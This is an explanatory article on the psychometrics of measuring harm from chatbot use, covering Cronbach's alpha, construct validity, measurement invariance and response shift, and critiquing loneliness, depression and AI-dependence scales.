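# Can Psychological Questionnaires Detect Harm from Chatbot Conversations?

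## What makes a questionnaire a valid measure of harm?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handle many tasks, while companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI are made for friendship, romance or role-play. Some people talk with these systems for months, often about private matters, and researchers want to know whether this harms them. They mainly use questionnaires, which are fixed sets of questions about loneliness, mood, wellbeing or attachment to the chatbot. The answers are added up to give a score. Psychologists call a questionnaire of this kind an instrument or a scale, and each question or statement in it an item.

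Chatbot conversations are suspected of causing several kinds of harm. A person may grow lonelier, see less of friends and family, or come to depend on the chatbot emotionally, feeling a need for it and distress when it is unavailable. Depression or anxiety may develop or worsen. The most serious concerns are suicidal thinking and delusional beliefs that a chatbot's replies reinforce. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, group the risks of prolonged use as socio-affective, cognitive, epistemic and clinical. They argue that many of these risks build up across conversations, so checking any single session would miss them. They propose treating the chatbot as "an intervention whose effects on humans can be measured", much as a medical researcher treats a drug.

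### Harm as a comparison

A chatbot has harmed someone if they are worse off than they would have been without it.

A single score can't show whether a chatbot harmed someone, because that depends on what the person would have scored without it. Take an imaginary loneliness scale that runs from 0 to 30, where higher scores mean more loneliness, and a woman who scores 18 after six months with a companion app. If she would have scored 18 anyway, the app made no difference to her loneliness, but if she would have scored 12, it harmed her. If she would have scored 24 because her marriage ended that spring, the app helped her, even though she is still lonely. Knowing that she scored 15 before she used the app wouldn't settle the question, since a rise of three points is consistent with all three cases. The app can also harm someone whose score falls. A man who goes from 18 to 15 was harmed if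 he would have gone down to 10 without it.

Measuring harm requires comparing two scores, and a questionnaire supplies only one. The other is the score the same person would have had at the same moment without the chatbot. Nobody can observe that score, so researchers have to estimate it from other people or other periods. They also have to specify what the person would have done instead of using the chatbot. An evening with a companion app may replace seeing friends, watching television, or lying awake, and the same use can be harmful compared with seeing friends but beneficial compared with lying awake. Some items ask respondents to make the comparison themselves ("Since I started using the chatbot I see my friends less"). Answers to these items record what respondents believe the chatbot caused, and those beliefs can be wrong.

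Even a well-designed comparison is of little use if the questionnaire does not measure what it claims to. Scores on a loneliness scale, for example, may mostly reflect low mood or a tendency to agree with any statement.

### From answers to a score

*Using Eye Tracking to Explore Facebook Use and Associations with Facebook Addiction* describes a questionnaire for an older technology, the Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale. It covers six symptoms from the general theory of addiction: salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), conflict, mood modification, withdrawal, tolerance (a need for more and more of the activity) and relapse. Respondents rate how often they experienced each one during the past year, from 1 for "very rarely" to 5 for "very often". The researcher adds up the answers for a total between 6 and 30.

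Each of these choices limits what a total score can mean. Someone who answers 3 to all six items scores 18, and so does someone who answers 5 to three items and 1 to the other three, though the second person may have a serious problem with withdrawal and the first may have none. The one-year recall period matters as much, because at the end of a four-week experiment, about 48 of the 52 weeks it covers would be from before the experiment began.

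Many scales also have a cut-off, a score at which a person changes category. *Adolescents' Internet addiction* used a questionnaire of eight yes-or-no items on which five or more "yes" answers class a respondent as addicted. A teenager with five "yes" answers is therefore in the same category as one with eight, but in a different category from one with four.

### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

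If a person could answer the same scale over and over, with no memory of the previous round, the totals would scatter around an average. Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, call that average the true score and the scatter random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in a group's scores that comes from differences in true scores. Since nobody can wipe respondents' memories, researchers usually estimate it from a single sitting with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. Cronbach (1951), in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests*, showed that alpha equals the average result of splitting the items into two halves in every possible way and checking how well the halves agree. With k items, the formula is:

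alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Variance, the square of the standard deviation (SD), measures how widely answers spread. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. The more the items rise and fall together, the more the total's variance exceeds that sum, and the closer alpha gets to 1. Bland and Altman (1997), in *Statistics notes*, give the example of a ten-item scale of physical impairment. Its item variances sum to 11.16 and its total has a variance of 77.44, so alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 11.16/77.44), or 0.95. They consider values of 0.7 to 0.8 satisfactory for comparing groups, but want at least 0.90 when a clinician will act on one patient's score.

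Individual scores need higher reliability than group averages because random errors largely cancel out across many people. The typical random error in one person's score is the SD multiplied by the square root of (1 − reliability). *Adolescents' Internet addiction* reported an alpha of 0.62 for its eight-item questionnaire and described it as acceptable. Taken at face value, that figure implies a typical error of about 0.6 SD for each teenager, which is large when a single answer can move someone across the cutoff. In the average of 500 teenagers, the same error shrinks to less than 0.03 SD.

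Sijtsma (2009) calls alpha a lower bound to reliability, often well below the true value, and shows that it is almost useless for judging whether the items measure one thing. He constructs three tests of six items, each item with a variance of 0.25. In the first, all six items are weakly related. The second has two unrelated groups of three items, and the third has three unrelated pairs. The relationships add up to the same total in each test, so alpha is 0.533 for all three. A researcher who mixed two questions on loneliness, two on sleep and two on money could therefore report the same alpha as one whose six questions all concerned loneliness. Alpha can also be raised by adding items. Doubling the first test to twelve items of the same quality raises it from 0.53 to about 0.70 without making any item more relevant.

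A very high alpha can be a bad sign. *Coefficient Alpha* lists long scales, near-duplicate items and narrow coverage among its possible causes. Ten rewordings of "I feel lonely" would produce a very high alpha but leave out most of what loneliness involves.

### What factor analysis adds

Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that could explain the correlations between a scale's items. Each item gets a loading on each factor, a number that shows how closely the item follows that factor.

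Sijtsma gives a real example, using a closely related method. In it, 828 people who lived near a foul-smelling factory answered eight items about how they coped. Alpha for all eight items was 0.778, which is acceptable for a single scale. Yet three items loaded mainly on one dimension and four on another, while the last loaded about 0.5 on each. The analysis suggested two ways of coping, which a single total score would have combined.

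Factor analysis groups questionnaire items, but researchers decide what to call each group. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias and colleagues, 2020) begins with experiments by the psychometrician Maul, who replaced the word "intelligence" in an established scale with the nonsense word "gavagai" and still obtained an alpha of 0.91 and a clean factor structure. Alpha was higher, at 0.96, when the items were mock-Latin filler text, and it also exceeded 0.91 when the items had no text, only a number.

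Arias and colleagues then tried to find out why. Of 610 people who answered the gavagai items, 81.3 per cent said they had given the word some meaning, and could therefore answer eight similar items consistently. The researchers made up adjectives such as "cethonit" for a second group of 548 people. A factor model fitted those answers almost perfectly, but closer analysis found three types of respondent: people who kept to the middle of the answer scale, people who tended to disagree, and people who answered more or less at random. These habits had made the answers look like measurements of a continuous trait. The error is to treat good fit as proof that a scale measures what it is named after, and Arias and colleagues are right not to blame factor analysis itself.

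### Evidence about what a score means

Psychologists call the thing a scale is meant to measure a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The paper argues that attributes such as anxiety have no perfect measure against which to check a test. Even an expert's opinion is only another sample of behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid" partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. They propose building a network of predictions about what the construct should and should not be related to, then testing it piece by piece.

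In practice, evidence from item content comes first: the items should cover the whole construct and little else. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two faults: construct underrepresentation, where a scale leaves out important parts of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance, where something outside the construct affects the scores. A scale can have both. A dependence scale made up of questions about hours of use would omit felt need and distress. One full of statements such as "I look forward to talking with it" would pick up enjoyment.

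Researchers use factor analysis to examine a scale's internal structure, which supports the scale's validity only if theory predicts that structure. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "High internal consistency may lower validity."

A test's correlations with other measures give more information about what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl describe a hypothetical test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, which supports anxiety. Its correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, which counts against ambition. Agreement with measures of the same thing is called convergent evidence, and distinctness from measures of other things is called discriminant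 evidence. Squared correlations can also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined to exclude knowledge, at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variance does not reflect creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with inventive problem-solving in a laboratory, about 36 per cent does, so the true share is between 36 and 84 per cent.

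A questionnaire predicts outside criteria when its scores can be used to predict something other than answers to more questionnaires, such as a clinician's later assessment or how many times a person meets with friends.

A scale used to detect harm has to register changes in a person's state, and this sensitivity deserves more weight than it usually gets. Cronbach and Meehl considered a retest after an experimental intervention more powerful than a simple retest, and Messick ranks responses to experimental treatment among the most illuminating evidence. Alpha doesn't measure sensitivity to change, because it is calculated from one sitting. A scale with items about life in general can distinguish lonely people from sociable ones very reliably, yet its scores may hardly change during a bad month. A scale can also be too sensitive, so that a passing irritation changes the total so much that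 it no longer reflects the person's usual condition.

The usual checks on a questionnaire's structure and stability cannot distinguish a disorder from an ordinary attachment. In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, Satchell, Fido and colleagues reworded items from widely cited scales of problematic social media use to ask about time spent with friends. The resulting measure of "friend addiction" passed both checks. Answers from 807 people yielded three factors, and scores were fairly stable over four weeks, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.86.

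In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) object to basing validity on correlations. They argue that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Validation research should then trace the process that leads from the attribute to the answer. For example, suppose a heavy chatbot user begins to disagree with the statement "I have no one to talk to" because he now counts the chatbot as someone. His score improves although he is as isolated from people as before, and a table of correlations might never reveal this. The requirement that the attribute exist may also be hard to meet, since "dependence on AI" may turn out to be a label for several loosely connected habits.

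Messick locates validity in the interpretation of scores and the actions people base on them, and he argues that researchers must keep testing whether a score's meaning holds across groups and settings. A study of harm needs the causal link that Borsboom and colleagues require, because without it a change in scores is not evidence of a change in the person. It also needs the testing Messick calls for, so that researchers don't simply assume that a link found in one population holds in another. Schimmack concludes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular measures is still unknown.

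### Screening, trial outcome and diagnosis

Validity also depends on what a questionnaire is used for. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (AERA, APA and NCME), the main American guidance, defines validity in terms of both what a score means and its proposed use. Shepard (2016) defends combining the two because researchers must then examine "the adequacy of tests for specific purposes".

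A screening tool picks out people who need a closer look. Its makers set a cut-off by weighing missed cases against false alarms, and they can tolerate a fair number of false alarms because an interview follows. A trial outcome compares the averages of groups, such as people with and without access to a chatbot. It needs no cut-off, but it must detect change within the length of the trial. A diagnosis is a clinician's judgement about one person. A questionnaire can inform that judgement but cannot replace it, because the clinician must consider the history and duration of the symptoms, the damage to daily life and other possible explanations.

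A questionnaire that does one of these jobs well may not do the others well. A loneliness scale with a reliability of 0.75 may be precise enough for a trial of 1,000 people, but its typical error for any one person is half an SD. A good screening cut-off makes a poor trial outcome. On the eight-item internet questionnaire, a trial that counted only cases would record no change in a teenager who went from no symptoms to four, but would count one who went from four to five as a new case of addiction. Averages also don't show how a change is spread across people. A rise of 0.1 SD in the mean loneliness of 1,000 chatbot users could mean that every user became very slightly lonelier, or that 50 became lonelier by 2 SD and the other 950 did not change.

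## Can general scales of loneliness, mood and wellbeing register harm from a chatbot?

Most chatbot studies borrow their outcome scales from older research on loneliness, ageing and mental illness. Mitchell and colleagues consider established scales well suited to tracking changes in people over time. This is reasonable for depression and anxiety scales, which clinicians have long used to follow patients through treatment. Scales of loneliness and social contact are more doubtful, because psychologists wrote them when the "someone" a person talks to could only be another human.

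The table describes six of the borrowed scales. PHQ stands for Patient Health Questionnaire, GAD for generalised anxiety disorder and WHO for the World Health Organization.

| Scale | Purpose | Period it asks about | Range and usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA loneliness scale, 8 items | Short measure of loneliness | None stated | 8 to 32, or an average from 1 to 4; no agreed cut-off |
| Lubben social network scale, 6 items | Finding isolated older people | None, except "at least once a month" for contact | 0 to 30; below 12 suggests a limited network |
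| PHQ-9 | Screening for depression and grading its severity | Past two weeks | 0 to 27; 10 or more |
| GAD-7 | Screening for generalised anxiety disorder | Past two weeks | 0 to 21; 10 or more |
| WHO-5 | Measuring positive wellbeing | Past two weeks | 0 to 100; 50 or below suggests poor wellbeing |
| Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, 6 selected items | Brief survey measure of wellbeing | None stated | Average of six answers; no cut-off |

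### Loneliness and social contact

The eight-item UCLA scale is a shortened version of a 20-item questionnaire from the University of California, Los Angeles. Respondents say how often each statement applies to them, from "never" to "often". Six statements describe something missing or painful, such as "I lack companionship" and "I feel left out". The other two, "I am an outgoing person" and "I can find companionship when I want it", are scored in reverse. None of the eight statements contains the word "lonely". *Prevalence of loneliness and association with depressive and anxiety symptoms among retirees* explains this omission as a way to reduce biased answers.

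Being outgoing is closer to a personality trait than to a state of loneliness. A chatbot could make someone lonelier without making them less outgoing, and the item about being outgoing would then dilute the change in the total score. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Psychometric properties of the short-form UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8) among Chinese adolescents*, tested the scale on 3,480 school students, and their analysis supported a six-item version without the two reverse-scored statements.

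A larger problem is that the total combines answers about different things. Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues, in *Reclassifying the UCLA ‘Loneliness’ Scales*, argue that the 20-item parent scale mixes feeling lonely with judging one's social network to be poor. They recruited 352 people in pairs who knew each other and had them rate both themselves and their partner, which let the researchers correct the correlations for random error and for each rater's habits. After correction, a three-item scale common in large surveys ("I lack companionship", "I feel left out", "I feel isolated from others") correlated 0.97 with the statement "I often feel lonely". Ignoring the sign, two items about other people, "There are people I can turn to" and "I have a lot in common with the people around me", correlated only 0.45 and 0.49 with that statement, but 0.81 and 0.91 with a scale of social support.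 The eight-item scale has items on both feelings and available company, so a chatbot user who feels better but has fewer people to turn to could end up with the same total as before.

The three-item loneliness scale doesn't specify a period, so one respondent may answer about this week and another about life in general. Maher and colleagues gave the scale twice, 10 to 14 days apart, and found a correlation of 0.72 between the two rounds. The correlations for single items were lower, from 0.47 to 0.66. Some of the difference between rounds is random error and some may be real change in how lonely people felt, but two rounds of answers aren't enough to separate them.

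Some evidence suggests that UCLA scores can change quickly. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which students completed the UCLA scale at the start and on day 15, and Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that daily texting with another student reduced loneliness. But this result is an improvement, and a scale that registers relief within two weeks may still be slow to register a gradual loss of friends. Some researchers also ask about the present moment. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial of the companion app Replika, used the 20-item UCLA scale alongside three such items, including "I want or need company right now".

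The Lubben scale counts people instead of measuring feelings. Respondents report how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, how many they can talk to about private matters and how many they could call on for help, then answer the same three questions about friends. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) used the scale with 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, of whom 100 scored below 12.

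The Lubben scale groups answers into bands: none, one, two, three or four, five to eight, and nine or more. A chatbot user who goes from eight close friends to five therefore keeps the same score. So does someone who used to see a friend every day and now hears from her once a month. The scale should register the loss of a last confidant, but it could miss the early stages of withdrawal from a wide circle of friends.

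### Depression, anxiety and wellbeing

The PHQ-9 lists the nine symptoms of major depression, among them low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, tiredness, poor concentration and thoughts of death or self-harm. Respondents say how often each has bothered them, from "not at all" (0) to "nearly every day" (3). The PHQ-8 leaves out the item on death and self-harm. The PHQ-2 keeps only low mood and loss of interest, with a usual cut-off of 3 out of 6. The GAD-7 has the same format and covers symptoms such as nervousness, restlessness and uncontrollable worry. Scores on both full scales change with treatment, and clinicians commonly consider a change of about five points on the PHQ-9, or four on the GAD-7, meaningful.

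A rise in a PHQ-9 score does not show which symptoms worsened. Someone who stays up until three in the morning with a companion app may go from 0 to 2 on each of the items for sleep, tiredness and concentration. That adds six points, enough to pass the five-point mark, with no change in mood. The person is worse off, but it would be a mistake to call the result depression. The PHQ-2 would miss this change because it covers none of these symptoms.

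The two-week period suits a month-long trial but works much less well in a survey with a year between rounds, because a user could go through a severe depressive episode in spring, recover by autumn and have the same score in both rounds.

All five WHO-5 items describe positive states, such as feeling cheerful, calm or rested. Respondents say how much of the time each applied, and researchers multiply the total by four to get a score out of 100. Researchers commonly treat a ten-point change as meaningful. Many healthy people score in the middle, so the scale can record a decline in someone who is not ill. But one item covers how much of the time daily life has been full of things that interest the respondent, and an absorbing role-play with a chatbot could raise the score on that item while the person's friendships lapse.

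The Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving is a long questionnaire about many aspects of a good life. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used six of its items, choosing the one with the highest loading for each of six constructs: life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from other people. The six items had an alpha of 0.88. The last three are about social life. If a study finds that users who spend less time with people have lower wellbeing on this score, some of the link may come from these three items.

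Answers to individual items can also change separately. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same six items with Character.AI users in two rounds about a year apart. The average for "I feel a sense of belonging in my community" was 4.50 in the first round and 3.82 in the second, a difference of 0.4 SD. The averages for "I feel bad most of the time" were 4.57 and 4.54. Part of the difference in belonging may reflect who answered, since only 439 of the original 1,182 people returned, and those with lower wellbeing at the start were more likely to return. Still, a single total would have made the difference in belonging harder to see by combining it with an item that barely changed.

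### Does a chatbot count as "someone"?

Some items are hard to apply to a chatbot, such as "There are people who give me support and encouragement" from the thriving items. Others are open to interpretation. A regular user of a companion app has to decide whether the app counts when she responds to "I lack companionship", "There is no one I can turn to" or "I can find companionship when I want it" on the eight-item UCLA scale.

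Suppose a man scores 27 on that scale in January, giving the loneliest possible answer to these three items (4 points each) and the next loneliest to the other five (3 points each). In spring he begins to confide in a chatbot and stops ringing his brother, the last person he still talked to. When he answers again in July, he counts the chatbot. He now "rarely" lacks companionship and "rarely" has no one to turn to (2 points each), and can "often" find companionship (1 point). His other five answers stay the same. His total falls to 20, so he scores as much less lonely although he has lost his only human confidant.

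He may really feel better, since loneliness is a feeling and a chatbot might relieve it. But his Lubben score would fall unless he counted the chatbot as a friend.

In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) reanalysed a survey of 467 adults who used conversational AI for social purposes. They sorted the adults into five profiles, ranging from people who treated the AI as an object to a small group who had an intimate bond with it. The profiles explained 34 per cent of the variance in relatedness (a sense of closeness and care) but only 4 per cent of the variance in loneliness on the three-item UCLA scale. Sahandi and Banks take this to mean that AI can meet immediate relational needs without resolving a wider disconnection from people.

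Their measures do not settle that. The relatedness items asked how interacting with the AI affected respondents' feelings of closeness, and the profiles also came from questions about the AI, so the two were likely to be strongly linked from the start. The loneliness items, by contrast, asked about companionship and isolation in general. One of the paper's headings uses the phrase "shifted loneliness", which the text never defines. Sahandi and Banks acknowledge that their loneliness measure did not distinguish between disconnection from people and disconnection from the AI, and that this may explain the weak result. The intimate group had the lowest average loneliness, 2.63 against 3.52 for the whole sample, but nobody knows how many of its members were thinking of the AI when they answered.

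The Guangzhou survey has a similar difficulty because, although Chen and colleagues excluded AI systems from the Lubben counts, they measured loneliness with the same three general items. People who used AI for companionship scored lower on loneliness than those who did not. The difference was 1.61 points on the 3-to-9 scale at the lower quartile of human connectedness and 0.67 points at the upper quartile. Real comfort could produce this pattern, because people with few confidants have the most to gain from a new one. But they also have the most reason to count a chatbot as company when they answer the loneliness items, which would produce the same pattern.

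Other researchers have reworded such questions. Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 1,131 Character.AI users how many relatives, and how many friends, they could talk to about private matters, and asked the same question about chatbots as part of a separate scale of chatbot use. Answers about chatbots averaged 2.89 on a six-step scale, close to the answer "two". The two questions about humans averaged 2.87 between them, so these users had about as many chatbots to confide in as they had friends or relatives. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes a bigger change, in which "AI chat tools" replaced "people online" throughout a 20-item scale of online support. The paper cautions against treating the adapted scale as equivalent to the original.

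Separate questions about chatbots are an improvement, but they don't show how people interpret the ordinary loneliness items. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which the same users would answer those items twice, once told to count only humans and once told they may count chatbots too.

### When the questions change their meaning

If users begin to count a chatbot as company only after some months, the scale measures something different at the end of a study from what it measured at the beginning. A scale has measurement invariance over time if people with the same level of loneliness give the same answers on both occasions, apart from random error. Researchers check this with a factor model that treats each answer as a sum:

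answer = intercept + loading × loneliness + error

An item's intercept is the expected answer from someone at the zero point of the loneliness factor, which researchers usually set at the first-round average. They first fit the model with loadings and intercepts free to differ between rounds. Then they force the loadings to be equal, and after that the intercepts too. If the fit becomes much worse at either step, the relation between loneliness and at least one item has changed. Average scores can be compared between rounds only if both the loadings and the intercepts are equal.

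Even a modest change in how users interpret the items can matter. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, found an SD of 0.77 on the 1-to-4 UCLA average at the start of their ChatGPT trial. Suppose users begin to count the chatbot as company, and so score 0.4 points lower on each of the three companionship items at the same level of loneliness. The eight-item average then falls by 3 × 0.4 / 8 = 0.15 points, about a fifth of an SD, although loneliness hasn't changed. Random assignment would not remove this error, because only people who talk to the chatbot have a reason to start counting it.

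The check works best when a few items shift differently from the rest. If every item shifts in proportion to its loading, the model cannot distinguish the result from a real change in loneliness.

Health researchers use the term response shift for a change in how a person understands or judges the questions. They became interested in it because some seriously ill patients rated their quality of life as highly as before, even as their health got worse. One form of response shift, called recalibration, is a change in a person's standards. A user accustomed to a chatbot's replies within seconds might feel neglected when a friend takes a day to answer, and report feeling left out more often even though the friend's behavior hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise the related possibility that constant access to a responsive companion could make the give-and-take of human relationships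 seem like too much effort.

Priorities can also change, so someone who comes to care less about local friendships may report the same life satisfaction after losing them. A concept can widen too, as it did for the man who came to count software as "companionship". Recalibration could make a user look lonelier than they would by their old standard, while a wider idea of companionship could make the same user look less lonely, so researchers can't assume that the bias is always in the same direction.

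To correct for response shift, researchers can ask people at the end of a study to rate how lonely they were at the beginning. The difference between this rating and the one they gave at the time is an estimate of the shift, though a poor one if people misremember. Researchers should not treat every response shift as mere error, however. A user who has stopped expecting anything from other people may have suffered a loss, and a scale whose questions cover only whether he lacks companionship would not record it.

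### How far one person's score must move

When the questions do keep their meaning, random error still affects any comparison of two scores from the same person. Clinical researchers often handle this with the reliable change index, which the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax set out in 1991:

reliable change = (x2 − x1) / (SD × √(2(1 − r)))

Here x1 and x2 are the person's first and second scores, SD is the spread of scores in the group and r is the reliability. The formula has a 2 under the square root because a difference between two scores contains the random error of both. If the person has not changed, the result will fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95 per cent of the time.

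The SD in the ChatGPT trial was 0.77. If we assume a reliability of 0.85 for illustration, the bottom of the fraction is 0.77 × √0.30, or 0.42, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.83. One person's average must therefore change by about 0.83 points on a scale that runs only from 1 to 4, or about seven points on the 8-to-32 total, before random error becomes an unlikely explanation.

A reliability of 0.85 is close to the alpha of 0.84 that *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Parental Phubbing Scale (PPPS)* reports for the scale's original validation, but it may be too high for some groups. *Network analysis of sleep disorders, anxiety, and loneliness* reports an alpha of 0.77 among older adults, which raises the threshold to about one full point.

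Such a threshold makes harm hard to detect in people who are already very lonely. Anyone who starts above 3.17 cannot worsen by 0.83 points, because the scale stops at 4. If scores followed a bell curve around the trial's starting average of 2.22, about one participant in ten would start that high. Even among 1,000 people whose loneliness had not changed, about 25 would appear reliably lonelier by chance, so a count of people who got worse means little without a similar count from a comparison group.

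Passing the threshold also doesn't show why a score moved. The man who began to count his chatbot went from 27 to 20, a drop of 0.875 on the 1-to-4 average, which is a reliable improvement by this formula.

A group average can reveal much smaller changes than one person's score can, because most of the random error cancels out. Real differences in how people change add some uncertainty, but a trial of 500 people may still detect an average shift of 0.1 points, about an eighth of the shift needed in a single participant's score. A larger sample does not correct for a change in how participants interpret the questions. If they start counting chatbots as company and this lowers the average loneliness score by 0.15 points, the false improvement will be the same size with 50 people or 50,000, but its margin of error will be narrower in the larger study.

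## What do questionnaires about chatbot dependence ask, and how were they tested?

Researchers can't tell from a general scale whether a respondent had the chatbot in mind. Since about 2023, psychologists have also written scales with questions about chatbots specifically, usually described as measures of dependence, addiction or problematic use. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, quotes an item from one of them: "If unable to use AI chatbots, I would feel anxious or uncomfortable." A user can answer this without deciding whether a chatbot counts as company. But researchers disagree about what chatbot dependence is, and scales with nearly the same name may cover quite different things.

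### Symptoms, reliance and bonds

Many of the new scales borrow from addiction research. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 items and was tested on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. According to *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025), the scale draws on the criteria for internet gaming disorder in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, and covers preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, loss of control, conflict and mood modification. The 20 items of the Conversational AI Dependence Scale similarly cover uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impact.

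Other items ask whether people rely on a chatbot to think or work. They make up half of LLM-D12, a 12-item scale named after large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Examples are "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making" and "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". For *Development and Validation of ChatGPT Reliance Scale*, Kazmi, Ahmad and Siddique surveyed 1,000 students in Pakistan about their reliance on ChatGPT, prompted by worries about students' originality and procrastination.

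The other half of LLM-D12 concerns an emotional bond, with items such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". *Attachment to artificial intelligence* (Kasturiratna and Hartanto, 2025) presents the AI Attachment Scale, which deals only with bonds and has subscales for emotional closeness, social substitution and normative regard. *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence* (Wei, Chueng and Liu, 2026) presents a five-item scale designed to measure emotional dependence separately from time spent and use for tasks. By contrast, *Development and Validation of the AI Dependence Scale for Chinese Undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes the AIDep-22, which combines emotional, functional and cognitive dependence with loss of control.

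| Scale | Items | What the items mainly cover | People in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | Addiction-like symptoms | 1,040 Taiwanese adults |
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | 20 | Addiction-like symptoms | 547 and 687 Chinese students, plus later surveys |
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8 | Symptoms and reliance together | 200 students in Paraguay (Spanish version) |
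| AIDep-22 | 22 | Symptoms, reliance and emotional dependence | Two samples of 400 Chinese students |
| LLM-D12 | 12 | Reliance (6 items) and emotional bond (6 items) | 526 users in the UK |
| AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence scale | 5 | Emotional dependence | 5,855 people |
| AI Attachment Scale | 15 | Emotional bond | 1,259 people in Singapore and the US |

### One scale from interviews to correlations

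The Conversational AI Dependence Scale was developed in a typical way. In *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) first asked 64 Chinese students to rate their own dependence from 1 to 9, then interviewed the 31 who scored above the average of 7.88. The interview questions drew on addiction theory and existing scales for smartphones, games and social media. The students described familiar symptoms such as withdrawal and relapse, but also "virtual intimacy" with the chatbot and "cognitive outsourcing", which means letting the chatbot think for them.

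Researchers can use interviews like these to learn about experiences they would not have thought to ask about. But because nobody with a low rating took part, the interviews could not show how dependent students differ from others who use chatbots just as much. The researchers also started from addiction theory, which made the students more likely to talk about symptoms of addiction.

The researchers next combined the interview results with items from seven older questionnaires. Six doctoral students helped revise the wording over several rounds, which left 51 items on eight dimensions. The finished scale can cover only topics included in these items, because the statistical analysis that follows can only remove items.

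Then 547 students answered all 51 items. To find weak items, the researchers compared the answers of the highest-scoring 27 per cent of students with those of the lowest-scoring 27 per cent. Every item distinguished the two groups. This is an easy test to pass, because each item counted towards the total scores used to form the groups.

Exploratory factor analysis, which groups items according to patterns in the answers, was much more selective. The researchers removed items that were not closely related to any factor or were related to several, along with any factor that had fewer than three items. This left twenty items on four factors, which accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the answers.

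Virtual intimacy was no longer a dimension, and the paper's discussion treats cognitive inertia as part of negative impact. Chen, Wang and colleagues had criticised earlier scales for neglecting what is specific to conversational AI, yet their own four dimensions could describe dependence on a smartphone almost as well. Factor analysis tends to keep items that resemble one another, so a topic with only four or five items in the pool can easily drop out, however much it matters to users.

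Confirmatory factor analysis tests whether answers fit a grouping of items that researchers fixed in advance, preferably using new people. For this test, 687 other students from the same cities answered the 20 items. The fit was just good enough on two common measures. The comparative fit index was 0.92 (the usual minimum is 0.90), and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) was 0.07 (the usual maximum is 0.08). This suggests that the items group in much the same way among similar students, but it can't establish that "uncontrollability" is the right name for one of the groups.

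The paper also reports that the four dimensions are distinct, but its figures don't fully support this. The test uses each dimension's average variance extracted, which is the average share of its items' variance that the dimension explains. The square root of this share should be larger than the dimension's correlation with any other dimension. Withdrawal and negative impact correlated 0.77, but the square root for negative impact was only 0.75, so these two dimensions may be largely the same thing. How to score uncontrollability and negative impact is also somewhat unclear, because the paper's list of loadings gives them six and five items respectively, while its discussion gives them five and six.

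The last step was to correlate the scale with other measures. In the table below, the figures for frequency of use and loneliness come from the 687 students, and the rest come from a further survey of 892 people.

| | Frequency of use | Loneliness | Friendship difficulties | Depression | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollability | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Withdrawal symptoms | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
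| Mood modification | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Negative impact | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| Total score | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.43 | −0.05 |

The total score obscures differences between the symptoms it combines. Uncontrollability and mood modification are associated with frequent use but have little association with loneliness. Withdrawal and negative impact are more closely related to loneliness than to frequency of use.

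The strongest correlations are the least informative because the measures overlap. Negative impact covers conflict between chatbot use and real-life relationships, and the measure of friendship difficulties includes the statement "I have noticed that my connection with offline friends has decreased". Someone who reports such conflict is likely to agree with that statement too, so the correlation of 0.78 partly reflects the similarity of the questions. A similar overlap may explain some of the 0.51 correlation between the total score and a scale of social media addiction, because both include questions about withdrawal, mood and conflict.

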